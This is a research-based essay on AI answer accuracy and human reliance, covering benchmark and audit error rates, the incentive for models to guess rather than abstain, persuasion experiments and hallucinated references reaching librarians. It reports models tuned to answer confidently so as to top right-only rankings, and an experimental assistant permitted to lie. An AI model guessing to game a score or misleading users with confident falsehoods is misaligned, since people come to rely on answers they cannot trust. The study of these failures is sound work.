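These habits are reasonable for someone in a hurry. A search engine that usually puts good pages first saves its users a lot of checking, and the students had no warning that the order had changed. Reputation is probably a better guide than design, because any site can buy a professional layout. But reputation is informative only if enough people have checked the site's content and shared what they found.

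### Abandoning an algorithm after it errs

Psychologists have found that people may judge an algorithm's mistakes more harshly than a person's. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) asked 361 people to predict how well business school students had done, using details from the students' applications. Some participants first saw a statistical model's predictions alongside the true results, some made their own predictions and saw how they had done, some did both, and some did neither. All then chose whether to be paid according to the model's next ten predictions or their own.

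The model was more accurate, and relying on it would have earned participants an average of $1.78 instead of $1.38. But participants who had seen its results were less likely to choose it than those who hadn't, even if they had seen it outperform them. Across five studies, 83 percent of the participants who saw both sets of predictions saw the model do better. The pattern also appeared when the alternative to the model was another participant's predictions, so pride in one's own judgement can't fully explain it.

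In one of the other tasks, participants ranked US states by number of airline passengers. Dietvorst and colleagues repeated that study with 1,036 people because some similar earlier studies had produced weaker results, and they found the effect again. People who had seen no predictions expected the model to rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but the correct figure was only six. Those who had seen its predictions expected about 15 or 16, so losing confidence had brought their trust closer to the model's real accuracy. But many of them then misjudged the alternative and switched to a human forecaster whose errors were nearly twice as large.

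Participants lost confidence in the model after seeing its errors in all four studies that tested this, but a person's errors had the same effect in only one. One reason may be that people expect humans to improve. In seven experiments, Reich, Kaju and Maglio (2022) found that people avoided algorithms partly because they assumed algorithms cannot learn from mistakes, and that pointing out an algorithm's ability to learn could make people less averse to it.

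### When people prefer the algorithm

People who have not seen an algorithm fail often prefer its advice to advice from other people. Logg and colleagues had 202 people estimate a man's weight from a photograph, then gave them all the same advice, 163 pounds, which was one pound off. Participants who thought the advice came from an algorithm moved their estimates 45 percent of the way toward it on average, compared with 30 percent for those who thought it came from other people. When Logg and colleagues asked researchers to predict the result of a similar experiment, the researchers expected participants to rely more on the advice from people.

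The two sets of results are compatible. Dietvorst and colleagues' participants also chose the model more often than the human if they had not seen the model's results. Logg and colleagues found that the preference for algorithms weakened when people had to choose between an algorithm's estimate and their own. National security professionals who made forecasts regularly gave the algorithm less weight than lay people did, which made their forecasts less accurate.

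*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) reports an experiment in which both US military cadets and members of the public rejected correct algorithmic advice more often than they accepted incorrect algorithmic advice. This is underreliance, but it does not show a special dislike of algorithms, because people also discount correct advice from other people. Testing for such a dislike requires an experiment that includes a human adviser. Antoniou (2025), in *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, varied whether participants thought that answers to economic questions came from a person or an algorithm, and found that they did not systematically favour answers they thought came from a person.

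Reviews of many studies suggest that people are slightly averse to AI on average, and that this depends on the task. *Not all AI is created equal* (2025) combined 440 results from about 76,000 people and found that responses to AI were on average about a fifth of a standard deviation less favourable than responses to the alternative. This means that in about 56 of 100 randomly chosen pairs, the response to the AI would be the less favourable one. The difference was close to zero in the most recent years. A review of 163 studies, described in MIT Sloan's *Why our minds sometimes say no — even when AI is right* (2025), found that people preferred AI when they thought it more capable than a human and saw no need for the decision to be tailored to them. People usually don't need a tailored answer to a short factual question, so there is little reason to expect them to refuse an AI's answer merely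 because it came from a machine.

### From the laboratory to the library

Many experiments have confirmed that people discount advice and that a credible source is more persuasive at first. The sleeper effect depends on when people learn about the source, and algorithm aversion depends on what they have seen the algorithm do and what they are asking it for. Even well-replicated effects may differ in size outside the laboratory. In the review of 440 results, more realistic studies found smaller differences between AI and the alternative.

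The judge-adviser experiment probably exaggerates how much people discount advice in a setting like a library. Participants have to commit to an answer first, and then receive advice they didn't ask for. Library users have chosen to ask, and usually have no answer to defend. They may well adopt the librarian's figure completely, which these experiments would count as a weight of 100 percent. Hovland and Weiss raised a related doubt about their own work, since their students had to read whatever the researchers handed them, while people outside a classroom can avoid sources they distrust.

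Learning is probably slower outside the laboratory. In Pescetelli and Yeung's first experiment, participants met each adviser 100 times, and those given feedback learned within moments if they were wrong. Someone who asks a reference desk two factual questions a year would need 50 years to gain as much experience, even if they checked every answer and always spoke to the same librarian.

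## How often AI answers are wrong

The accuracy of AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Gemini is much easier to measure than that of a library reference desk, because researchers can ask them thousands of test questions without posing as library users. Yet in tests since early 2025, the share of wrong answers has ranged from about 9 percent to more than 60 percent. Much of this spread comes from differences in what the researchers asked, what they counted as wrong, which model they tested and whether it could search the web.

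An AI assistant runs on a large language model, a program that can answer from patterns it learned in training. Many assistants can also search the web and write an answer from the pages they find. Google does this in AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above many of its search results whether or not the user wants them.

### Answers from memory

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* tests factual recall with difficult questions from several economically important fields. Its index is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so an abstention counts as zero. When the test began in November 2025, even the best models scored only slightly above 0, so they gave almost as many wrong answers as right ones (Artificial Analysis, 2025). In a 2026 ranking by Artificial Analysis, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led with 44, one point ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Claude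 Fable 5.2 has since scored 67.

Artificial Analysis also publishes the share of right answers, so the share of wrong ones follows by subtraction.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Neither, mostly abstentions | Right, as a share of right and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67% | 24% | 9% | 74% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 12% | 9% | 87% |

The newer model gave half as many wrong answers because it got more questions right, while it abstained about as often as the older one. When it didn't answer correctly, it still gave a wrong answer more often than it abstained. Both models were run at their highest-effort settings, so people using a cheaper or free model will probably see more errors on questions this hard.

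### Google's overviews on a hard quiz

The best-known test of AI Overviews appeared in *The New York Times* in April 2026, in an article the Miami Herald reprinted as *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?* At the Times's request, a startup called Oumi ran 4,326 Google searches using SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions with known answers that OpenAI had compiled. The overviews were right 85 percent of the time in October 2025 and 91 percent in February 2026, after Google switched to a newer model, Gemini 3. One incorrect overview gave 1987 as the year Bob Marley's home became a museum, but a Jamaican newspaper had reported the opening in May 1986.

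Webb (2026), in *Oumi’s Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy*, explains that Oumi could fully assess only 1,609 of the Gemini 3 overviews, because it left out those whose sources it could not retrieve exactly. With that sample, the margin of error on the 91 percent figure is about 1.4 points. Accuracy rose from 89 to 94 percent on the 158 questions that Oumi could assess in both rounds, but with so few questions, that improvement could be chance. Another AI model, GPT-5, marked the answers, and Oumi's staff checked only a small sample by hand. The marking covered only the answer to the question itself, so an overview could count as correct even if it added a false detail.

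Google objected that SimpleQA contains mistakes and does not reflect what people search for. The first objection probably matters little, since Webb notes that Gemini models score within about 3 points of their SimpleQA results on Google's own corrected version. The second is stronger because OpenAI kept only questions that at least one model had failed in a preliminary round, according to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*. Hubbertz had objected to the tests of librarians on similar grounds.

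Suppose an older model gets 100 of 1,000 everyday questions wrong, and a tester builds a test from only those 100. A newer model that gets 30 of the original 1,000 wrong, all of them among the 100, is right 97 percent of the time on everyday questions but scores only 70 percent on the test. For this reason, SimpleQA scores probably understate how often models are right about ordinary facts, though the test is still useful for comparing models.

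OpenAI designed SimpleQA for models without internet access, so searching the web makes the questions easier. In Google's own test, Gemini 3 was wrong 28 percent of the time without web search, while the overviews were wrong 9 percent of the time. If the two sets of questions were about equally hard, searching removed roughly two-thirds of the errors. It can't remove them all, because the model may misread a good page. When asked what year the cellist Yo-Yo Ma entered the Classical Music Hall of Fame, Google linked to the list that included his name but said there was no record of his induction.

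This test did not measure how well people would have done with the ordinary search results, but in one case they would have done better. A man in Toronto asked Google when the wrestler Hulk Hogan had died and was shown an overview saying there were no credible reports of his death. A newspaper headline about the death appeared just below it.

### Searches people really make

Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, avoided artificial questions by using searches that were trending on Google. They ran 55,393 of them in March and April 2026. An overview appeared for 13.7 percent of all the searches and 64.7 percent of those phrased as questions.

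The *Times* article estimated that Google was giving tens of millions of wrong answers an hour. Google handles more than 5 trillion searches a year, or about 570 million an hour. If every search produced an overview, a 9 percent error rate would mean about 51 million wrong answers an hour. But if only 13.7 percent of searches produce one, the figure falls to about 7 million. Both figures assume that ordinary searches are as hard as the questions in SimpleQA.

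Xu and colleagues then used an AI model to divide the overviews into 98,020 claims and compare each with the pages the overview cited. The pages supported 89.0 percent of the claims and contradicted 2.7 percent. In one contradiction, an overview described the Artemis II mission as orbiting the Moon, but according to the cited page the spacecraft would loop around it without entering orbit. The sources conflicted on another 1.4 percent of claims, and the researchers found no support for 7.0 percent. The 7.0 percent figure may be too high because the researchers did not read social media pages, and YouTube, Facebook and Instagram were among the five sites that overviews cited most.

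These percentages measure whether a page supports each claim, not whether the claim is true. The page can be wrong, and an unsupported claim can be true. The percentages also count individual claims, while users are more likely to care about whole answers. The average overview contained about 13 claims, so 100 overviews would contain roughly 143 unsupported ones. Every overview would have at least one if these were spread evenly, but only 11 would have any if they were concentrated in as few overviews as possible.

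### Health questions

Errors are more serious in medicine. In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) put 3,610 health questions to Google in September 2026 and received an AI overview for 96.4 percent. The questions came from HealthBench, a set of realistic health conversations that OpenAI published with marking schemes written by physicians. The median question was 31 words long, much longer than a typical search.

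The overviews earned 54.2 percent of the available points for accuracy and 21.6 percent of those for completeness. Physicians gave points for things a good answer should include, such as a warning that the evidence is uncertain, and took points away for false or misleading statements. An overview could therefore lose accuracy points for an omission even if every sentence was true, so the accuracy score, though close to the figure in the 55 percent rule, does not mean that 46 percent of the answers were wrong.

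Another result is closer to a rate of harmful error. In some of the marking schemes, physicians listed a specific inaccurate or dangerous claim that an answer should avoid, such as advice to take a double dose of the blood thinner warfarin after missing one. In those cases, 22.2 percent of the overviews contained the kind of content they had warned against. Physicians probably wrote these warnings where mistakes were likely, so the rate for all health questions may be lower.

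The AI model GPT-4.1 marked the answers. On a sample of 3,000 examples, it agreed with physicians slightly more often than physicians agreed with one another. This is reassuring about the marker, but physicians often disagree about whether an answer meets a standard, so no marker could make the percentages very precise.

Agnoli and colleagues also estimated that cited pages supported only 56.7 percent of the statements that cited them. Oumi had put the share of supported claims at 67 percent, and Xu and colleagues at 89 percent. The studies covered different subjects, which explains part of the difference, but their methods also differed. Xu and colleagues searched the full text of every page an overview cited, while Oumi searched only the passages that Google's links pointed to, which are less likely to contain support for a claim. Agnoli and colleagues used an automated checker that tended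 to miss support that human readers could see, and adjusted their estimate accordingly.

In the health study, overviews whose statements matched their sources more closely were no more accurate by the physicians' standards.

### News questions

The largest audit of AI answers about the news is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC. Journalists at 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries marked 2,709 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity without knowing which assistant had written each one. The 30 main questions came from real audience searches, such as "Who is the Pope?" and "Is Trump starting a trade war?", and were not chosen for difficulty.

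The EBU study found a significant issue in 45 percent of the AI answers. An inaccuracy counted as significant if it could materially mislead the reader. An answer could also fail because its sources did not support it, it presented an opinion as fact, or it lacked context. The published breakdown makes it possible to separate factual errors from these other problems.

| Assistant | Any significant issue | Significant sourcing issue | Significant factual inaccuracy, apart from misquotation |
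|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% | 14% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% | 18% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% | 20% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% | 16% |

Gemini was by far the worst overall but had the fewest significant factual inaccuracies. Its 76 percent figure therefore overstates how often it misstated the facts, and anyone who avoided it for that reason would have chosen a less accurate assistant. Across all four assistants, about 17 percent of answers had a significant factual inaccuracy, or 20 percent with misquotations included. The 20 percent figure is a better guide than 45 percent to how often assistants mislead people on real questions, though it applies only to news in mid-2025.

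The rate varied widely between questions. Excluding sourcing problems, 9 percent of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup had a significant issue, compared with 47 percent of answers about how many people had died in an earthquake in Myanmar. Assistants often gave outdated facts. ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini each named Francis as pope in late May 2025, although he had died in April, and Copilot did so in an answer that also gave the date he died. In Crowley's test, librarians had similar trouble with recent changes.

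The journalists worked for organisations that compete with AI assistants for readers, so they may have marked the answers strictly. Hiding the assistants' names kept this from biasing the comparison between assistants, but strict marking could still have raised the overall rate of problems they reported. The EBU had project teams check every significant issue for evidence, which makes outright unfair marking less likely.

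The BBC had run a similar test six months earlier. Between the two rounds, the share of answers in the BBC's sample with any significant issue fell from 51 to 37 percent, a drop too large to be chance. The share with a significant accuracy issue fell from 31 to 25 percent, which could be chance. The two rounds are not fully comparable. The second used free versions of assistants that the BBC had mostly tested in paid versions, which would hide some of the improvement, but it also had fewer questions about fast-moving stories, which would exaggerate it.

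Neither round covers the assistants of late 2026. In the audit, the free version of ChatGPT ran on GPT-4o and Gemini ran on 2.5 Flash. The EBU (2025) said it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis, but Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026), a report on a July 2026 event, still quoted the 2025 figures.

The Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University found an even higher error rate. Fortune (2025) reported in March of that year that the eight AI search tools the center tested were wrong more than 60 percent of the time and rarely admitted uncertainty. But the center tested whether the tools could cite news articles accurately, which is closer to a bibliographic question at a reference desk than to a factual one. A tool that names the wrong article may still be right about the events in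 it. The result is also more than a year and a half old, so it is now mainly of historical interest.

Newer tests of chatbots on news and public affairs are more favourable, though they measure different things. In August 2026 the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims in the news, put 30 questions based on foreign propaganda to six chatbots and four search engines. One question was why Ukraine had bombed a monastery in Kyiv that Russia had in fact shelled, and every chatbot caught the falsehood (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*). Huo (2026), in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, reports that the chatbots mostly debunked the false stories and did better than the search engines, while the AI summaries above search results did worse. People who judge all AI answers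 by these summaries may therefore underrate the chatbots.

Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. Its *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* found that they answered many of the questions reliably, and that no chatbot repeated the main false claims about sensitive subjects such as asylum support. But some presented old rules as current, or gave the rules for one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere. *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure* (Jordaan, 2026) describes three other audits, which also found that chatbots could get the facts right but fail on context and judgement.

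The daily repetition matters because a chatbot may answer the same question differently each time. Asking each question once can provide an estimate of a chatbot's average accuracy over many questions, but it can't show whether a particular question will get the same answer tomorrow.

### Why models guess instead of abstaining

In Paskoff's test of health libraries, librarians who lacked an answer usually referred the caller elsewhere. AI assistants hardly ever decline to answer. In the EBU audit, they refused only 17 of 3,113 questions, or 0.5 percent, compared with 3 percent in the BBC's first round. The EBU cites NewsGuard's finding that chatbots failed to respond to 31 percent of its test questions in August 2024 and to none a year later, while the rate of false information nearly doubled. NewsGuard's questions concern false claims in the news, so that increase is weak evidence about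 ordinary questions. Still, the two trends are connected, because a chatbot that answers every question will also answer those it is likely to get wrong.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) offer a two-part explanation in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. The first part concerns the early stage of training, when a model learns from a huge body of text. If nothing in that text lets the model distinguish a true statement from a plausible false one, it will sometimes produce the false one. For instance, a museum's opening year may appear so rarely that 1987 looks as likely as 1986.

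The second part explains why later training doesn't remove the problem. Developers compare models on tests that mostly give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a guess has probability *p* of being right, its expected score is

*p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × 0 = *p*.

Under right-or-wrong marking, an abstention scores 0, so guessing is better however small the chance *p* of being right. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) also concludes that the best strategy under this marking is never to abstain.

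A penalty changes this. If a wrong answer loses *w* points, the expected score of a guess is

*p* − *w*(1 − *p*),

which is above zero only when *p* is greater than *w*/(1 + *w*). The table shows the expected score of a guess under three marking schemes.

| Chance that the guess is right | No penalty | Wrong answer loses 1 point | Wrong answer loses 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.30 | −0.40 | −1.80 |
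| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 |

With a penalty of one point for a wrong answer, a model should answer only if it is more than 50 percent likely to be right. With a penalty of three points, it should answer only if it is more than 75 percent likely to be right. The user in the first section's example should likewise check any answer that is less than 75 percent likely to be right. The *AA-Omniscience* index in effect uses a penalty of one point, so it still rewards some guesses that this user would be better off without.

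As with the library tests, a penalty for wrong answers can reverse a ranking. Suppose two models can each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly without guessing, and would get a quarter of the other 40 right if they guessed. The first model guesses at all 40 and gets 70 right and 30 wrong overall. The second leaves them unanswered and gets 60 right and none wrong. The first wins by 70 to 60 if only right answers count, but loses by 40 to 60 if a point is deducted for each wrong answer. A developer who wants to top a ranking that counts only right answers has a reason to release the first model, although only the second gives answers that a user can accept without checking.

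Kalai and colleagues therefore want the organisations that run the most influential tests to change their scoring. They doubt that adding more tests for false statements would help much, because the existing rankings would still reward guesses. Three of the four work or worked at OpenAI, whose models compete in these rankings, so they are well placed to know what developers respond to. But their argument shows only that an incentive exists, and other pressures may have the same effect. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* suggests that models may also learn to sound certain because the people who rate their answers during training prefer confident ones.

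Some experimental evidence suggests that incentives matter. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026), models earned one reward during training for a correct answer and a separate one for saying "I don't know". Moderate rewards for abstaining substantially reduced wrong answers without greatly harming performance, particularly in larger models. Developers would still have to decide how much to reward abstention, because a model can avoid errors by answering almost nothing. In the earlier ranking by Artificial Analysis, a very small model called MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest hallucination rate, at 1 percent. The rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it should have abstained, and MiniCPM5-1B presumably declined nearly every question it could not answer.

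## Whether people learn when to rely on AI answers

AI assistants rarely decline to answer, so users must decide which answers to accept. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) reports that 49 percent of US adults used chatbots in February 2026, up from 33 percent in 2024, when the question was worded slightly differently. About 42 percent used them to search for information and 20 percent to get medical advice, and 24 percent used them every day. Sixty percent read the AI summaries above search results.

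### What people say about trust and checking

Survey figures on trust depend heavily on whom the researchers count. The University of Oxford describes the Digital News Report 2026 as a survey of almost 100,000 people in 48 markets. According to Press Gazette, a fifth of respondents said they trusted chatbots' answers, but only 6 percent did in the United Kingdom. The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low* puts trust in AI-generated news at 44 percent among active users. In six countries surveyed for the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025*, half of those who came across AI answers in their searches trusted them.

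Users may trust AI more than non-users do because it has worked well for them, or because people who distrust it don't use it. A single survey can't distinguish between these explanations.

People can distrust AI companies and still believe a chatbot's answer to a factual question, such as the population of Montana. In a CNN poll reported by Good Morning America, 69 percent of Americans had little or no trust in AI companies to do what is best for their users. Pew's figures show that pessimism about AI doesn't keep people from using it. Adults under 30 were the most likely to expect it to harm society, yet adults under 50 were twice as likely as older ones to use ChatGPT.

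In the Digital News Report, 42 percent of people who use chatbots for news said they always or often click through to the original sources. The Decoder reports 4 percent, which is consistent with this because about 10 percent of respondents use chatbots for news each week, and 42 percent of that group is about 4 percent of all respondents. In the six-country survey, a third of people who saw AI search answers said they consistently clicked through, and 28 percent said they rarely or never did.

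These are people's own accounts of their habits, which may be flattering. As with Wikipedia's references, a click is also not necessarily a check.

### Five conversations with an assistant

Jones and colleagues measured reliance directly in four experiments. Each participant first answered 30 questions with two possible answers, mostly on physics, probability and logic, and rated their confidence in each answer. One question was whether a billiard ball or a scale model of the Earth of the same size is smoother. Intuition was little help, as students in a trial run got 47 percent right, slightly worse than guessing.

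The participant then discussed five of the questions with an AI assistant, for up to five minutes each, and answered them again. In the first four conversations, the assistant argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. It took the participant's side in two of the four, so its agreement did not indicate whether it was right. In the fifth, it always argued against the participant's answer, and the researchers recorded whether the participant switched to the assistant's answer. Some participants were told the right answer after each conversation, while others got no feedback.

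The table shows the share of participants who switched in the fifth conversation, grouped by how often the assistant had been right in the first four.

| Experiment | Participant's confidence in their own last answer | Feedback | Always right | Half right | Always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, 123 students | Low | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| Second, 128 students | Low | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
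| Third, 106 students | High, and correct | Yes | 67% | Not tested | 21% |
| Third, 97 students | High, and correct | No | 38% | Not tested | 48% |
| Fourth, 140 adults online | High | Yes | 90% | 55% | Not tested |

Participants followed a reliable assistant much more than an unreliable one when they received feedback, but the assistant's record made no detectable difference when they did not. The gap between 48 and 38 percent could be due to chance, so it is not evidence that people preferred the assistant that was always wrong. The third experiment is the best test of feedback because the researchers assigned it at random.

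The third experiment also shows that people used feedback to learn the assistant's average accuracy, but not how to recognise an error. In the last conversation, the assistant always argued for the wrong answer against a participant who was confident and correct. Among participants whose assistant had been right four times, 67 percent of those who had received feedback gave up their correct answer, compared with 38 percent of those who had not. Learning that the assistant was reliable made them more likely to accept its first mistake, although trusting it was reasonable after four right answers.

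An assistant that is right half the time on a two-option question is no more accurate than a coin flip. Even so, 80 percent of the unsure participants who received feedback followed such an assistant. This probably did little harm to their accuracy, because their own answers were also right only about half the time.

Following an assistant that has been wrong four times out of four is harder to defend, since the sensible response is to pick the other answer. In the first experiment, that assistant's influence on questions people felt sure about fell from 56 percent in the first conversation to 35 percent in the fourth, counting only the questions on which it disagreed with them. On the last question, where they were unsure, 61 percent followed it, although they rated their likelihood of taking its advice in real life at an average of only 2.5 out of 7. Most people who ask a chatbot or a reference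 desk a question are presumably unsure too.

A wrong answer is evidently more convincing when the assistant discusses and explains it. In the third experiment, 42 percent of participants who discussed the question with the assistant switched to its answer, compared with 17 percent of those who saw only a one-line message stating that answer.

### AI advisers and human ones

In the fourth experiment, some participants were advised by another participant, who had the same instructions to persuade as the AI. Across all five conversations, people ended up with the AI's answer 83 percent of the time and the human adviser's answer 65 percent of the time. The AI had an advantage from the first conversation, when it persuaded people who disagreed with it 83 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for human advisers. Jones and colleagues conclude that people tend to start with high trust in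 AI assistants and then lose it, rather than build trust from a low level.

Participants were more likely to follow the AI if it had a good record, but a human's record made little difference. In the last conversation, 51 percent of participants followed a human who had always been right and 45 percent followed one who had been right half the time, a difference that could be due to chance.

This does not show that people would trust a chatbot over a librarian. The human advisers had to defend whichever answer the researchers assigned, often on subjects they knew little about. Even when assigned the correct answer, they made false statements in 35 percent of conversations, compared with about 5 percent for the AI. One told a participant that Mount Everest is less than a mile tall. People may have discounted the human advisers because their explanations were poor.

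### How far these results apply

The researchers had instructed the assistant to defend its assigned answer and allowed it to lie. Real assistants' mistakes are usually unintended, which may make them easier or harder to catch. Participants could not look anything up and earned nothing extra for being right. The first three experiments used students at one university, and the fourth gave everyone feedback, so the evidence that people fail to learn without feedback comes only from those students.

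Few real assistants are wrong half the time on ordinary questions, let alone every time. The experiments are therefore a poor guide to how often people are misled, and people would learn more slowly in practice. If an assistant is right 90 percent of the time, the first five answers a user checks have a 59 percent chance of all being right.

All five conversations also took place in one session. Someone who uses a chatbot for months might learn which subjects it often gets wrong, or might stop checking its answers after a long run of good ones. None of the experiments or surveys described here followed the same users for that long, so it is unclear which is more common.

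### When people can look things up

In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 participants six multiple-choice questions, each with a chatbot's answer and links to its sources. Three of the answers were right and three were wrong, and participants were free to check them. For example, when asked which animals other than primates first recognised themselves in a mirror, the chatbot answered either bottlenose dolphins, which is correct, or Asian elephants. Some participants saw plainly worded answers, while others saw a warm version that began "Amazing question!" and included emojis.

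Participants could ask the chatbot more questions, press a button to search Google or use any other website. A browser extension recorded which pages they opened.

Yazan and colleagues then estimated how various factors changed the odds that a participant would choose the chatbot's answer. Odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so a 90 percent chance is odds of 9. The table shows their estimates converted into multipliers of those odds. Except for warmth, each multiplier is for a one-standard-deviation increase, roughly the difference between an average participant and one who scored higher than five-sixths of the group.

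| Factor | Odds of agreeing when the chatbot was right | Odds of agreeing when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| More trust in chatbots | × 1.7 | × 2.0 |
| More familiarity with the topic | × 1.4 | × 1.5 |
| Stronger belief that the question was hard for the chatbot | × 0.2 | × 0.15 |
| Warm instead of neutral wording | × 1.9 (could be chance) | × 2.1 |

Each factor shifted participants' agreement with the chatbot in the same direction whether its answer was right or wrong. Trusting participants accepted more right answers and more wrong ones. Those who thought a question was too hard for the chatbot rejected more right and wrong answers, and were slightly less accurate overall. People who felt familiar with a topic were, if anything, easier to mislead about it.

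Yazan and colleagues emphasise that warmth made people agree more with wrong answers. The estimated effect on right answers was almost as large and only narrowly missed statistical significance, so the data give little reason to think that warmth increases agreement with wrong answers more than with right ones. Warmth did not clearly change how often participants chose the right answer.

The timing of the ratings also complicates the results. Participants rated their trust in chatbots after finishing the task, and rated how hard each question was for the chatbot after answering that question. Catching the chatbot in an error might therefore have lowered their trust ratings and raised their difficulty ratings.

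Familiarity with AI did seem to help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Participants who said they understood terms such as "hallucination" and "large language model" were more likely to find the right answer when the chatbot was wrong, and not significantly less likely when it was right. They did not open more pages than other participants, so they may have been better at judging what they read.

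### Who checked, and what they checked

Whether participants checked answers depended mostly on habit. Excluding AI tools, 82 of the 199 participants opened at least one other web page for all six questions, and 63 opened none for any question. Including AI tools, 28 percent opened no other page during the whole task.

People were no more likely to check the chatbot's wrong answers than its correct ones. Many said afterwards that they had checked answers that sounded wrong, but the tracking suggests that this intuition did not help them find the errors.

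*Verification Without Distrust* (2026) suggests that people may check a chatbot out of routine, largely regardless of how much they trust it. Yazan and colleagues' participants did have settled routines, but those who trusted chatbots more were much less likely to visit ordinary websites, which fits less well with the idea that trust matters little.

Hardly anyone used the chatbot's own links, although every initial answer had them. They accounted for about 1 percent of visits to pages other than AI tools, or roughly 20 visits for 1,194 answers. Participants who wanted to check an answer usually went elsewhere, often through the search button. People's claims in surveys about clicking through would suggest much more use of the links, but the surveys asked about news, and these participants had a search button on the same page.

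Opening a larger number of ordinary web pages did not make participants noticeably more accurate. The researchers deliberately chose questions on which websites conflict, so searching would probably help more with simpler facts. Participants who consulted other AI tools were more accurate on average. But each participant did no better on the questions where they used those tools most, so the tools may not have been the reason.

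These participants probably checked more than people do at home. They knew the extension was recording them, they earned a small bonus for accuracy, and many others had dropped out rather than install it.

### Invented references in published papers

Researchers have strong professional reasons to check an AI tool's work, but some let errors through. Maxim Topaz, an associate professor of nursing at Columbia University, routinely used AI tools to polish his papers. *AI hallucinations are infiltrating expert work* (Bove, 2026) describes how a journal asked him about a reference. Topaz's group audited 2.5 million biomedical papers, and Price (2026) reports that about one in 277 of those indexed in PubMed in 2026 contained invented references.

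That is less than half of one percent, but it doesn't measure how often researchers fail to check, because many authors will not have used AI for their references and others will have caught the inventions before publication. The audit also missed references to real papers that don't support the claim, which a researcher quoted by Price considers the bigger problem. Invented references also existed before chatbots. Gizmodo's *Librarians Are Tired of Being Accused of Hiding Secret Books* reports that at least 400 papers had cited one nonexistent article by 2017.

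### Requests for works that don't exist

Some people ask librarians for works that AI invented. Sarah Falls of the Library of Virginia told Vergano, in *AI Slop Is Spurring Record Requests for Imaginary Journals*, that her library estimates ChatGPT generated 15 percent of the reference questions it receives by email. Only some of these questions cite works that don't exist, so the share of requests for invented works must be lower. Paul, in the later *Librarians can’t keep up with bad AI*, omits the limit to email and applies the 15 percent to all of the library's reference questions.

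The estimate comes from one library, and it is unclear how staff recognised the questions as ChatGPT's. Librarians elsewhere describe the same problem without giving numbers. Michigan librarians reported a growing number of requests for nonexistent references, according to WKAR's *Michigan librarians say they're being asked to find non-existent references* (2026). In August 2025, researchers were still recruiting academic library workers for a survey on the subject (Edwards, *Call for Participation*, 2025).

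It can take a long time to confirm that an invented work doesn't exist. A librarian writing for the Library of Virginia describes a request for an article attributed to a noted legal historian, with a journal, issue and date that matched a real publication. Unique archival records are even harder to rule out, because there is no second copy to look for in another library's catalogue. In a report reproduced by the AI Incident Database, Emilia Marcyk of Michigan State University says that before ChatGPT she could be fairly certain that a citation someone sent her existed somewhere.

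Some people don't believe a librarian who tells them that a source doesn't exist. Slashdot's *Librarians Are Being Asked To Find AI-Hallucinated Books* cites a Library Freedom Project survey in which library users increasingly trusted chatbots over librarians and became defensive when told that a title didn't exist. The International Committee of the Red Cross now tells researchers that a missing reference doesn't mean it is withholding information. But librarians are probably more likely to remember users who argue than users who accept the answer, so these accounts don't show how often people reject it.

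The requests are also a sign that some people check AI answers. Marcyk says some users now arrive with an answer they want to verify, and even a person who only wants to read the cited article will discover that it can't be found. The library's count doesn't include people who accept a chatbot's summary without looking for the source.

Other users may not know that AI was involved. In 2025 the *Chicago Sun-Times* printed a summer reading list of 15 books, ten of which did not exist. The freelancer who wrote it had used AI without checking the results. 404 Media's *Librarians Are Being Asked to Find AI-Hallucinated Books* reports that reference librarian Eddie Kristan then received requests for the same invented titles from readers who had trusted the newspaper.

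A columnist for Information Today expected requests for nonexistent articles to fall as the problem became better known, but they kept coming. This is weak evidence that users don't learn, because Pew's figures imply that there were about 50% more users in 2026 than in 2024. Even if each user had become a third less likely to send such a request, the total would have stayed about the same.

### Experience, expertise and visible errors

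People become more careful after seeing an assistant fail. Jones and colleagues found this in every experiment with feedback, and people in earlier studies abandoned an algorithm after watching it err. In the fourth experiment, 55 percent of participants followed an AI adviser that had made two visible errors in four conversations, compared with 90 percent who followed one without those errors.

But people have to see that an answer was wrong, and only suspecting it may not be enough. In the second and third experiments, participants who got no feedback often resisted the assistant's false claims in the early conversations, when they felt sure of their own answers. Yet on the last question they were as likely to follow the assistant as people whose assistant had always been right. Jones and colleagues suggest that these participants were confident enough to keep their own answers but not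 to conclude that the assistant was unreliable.

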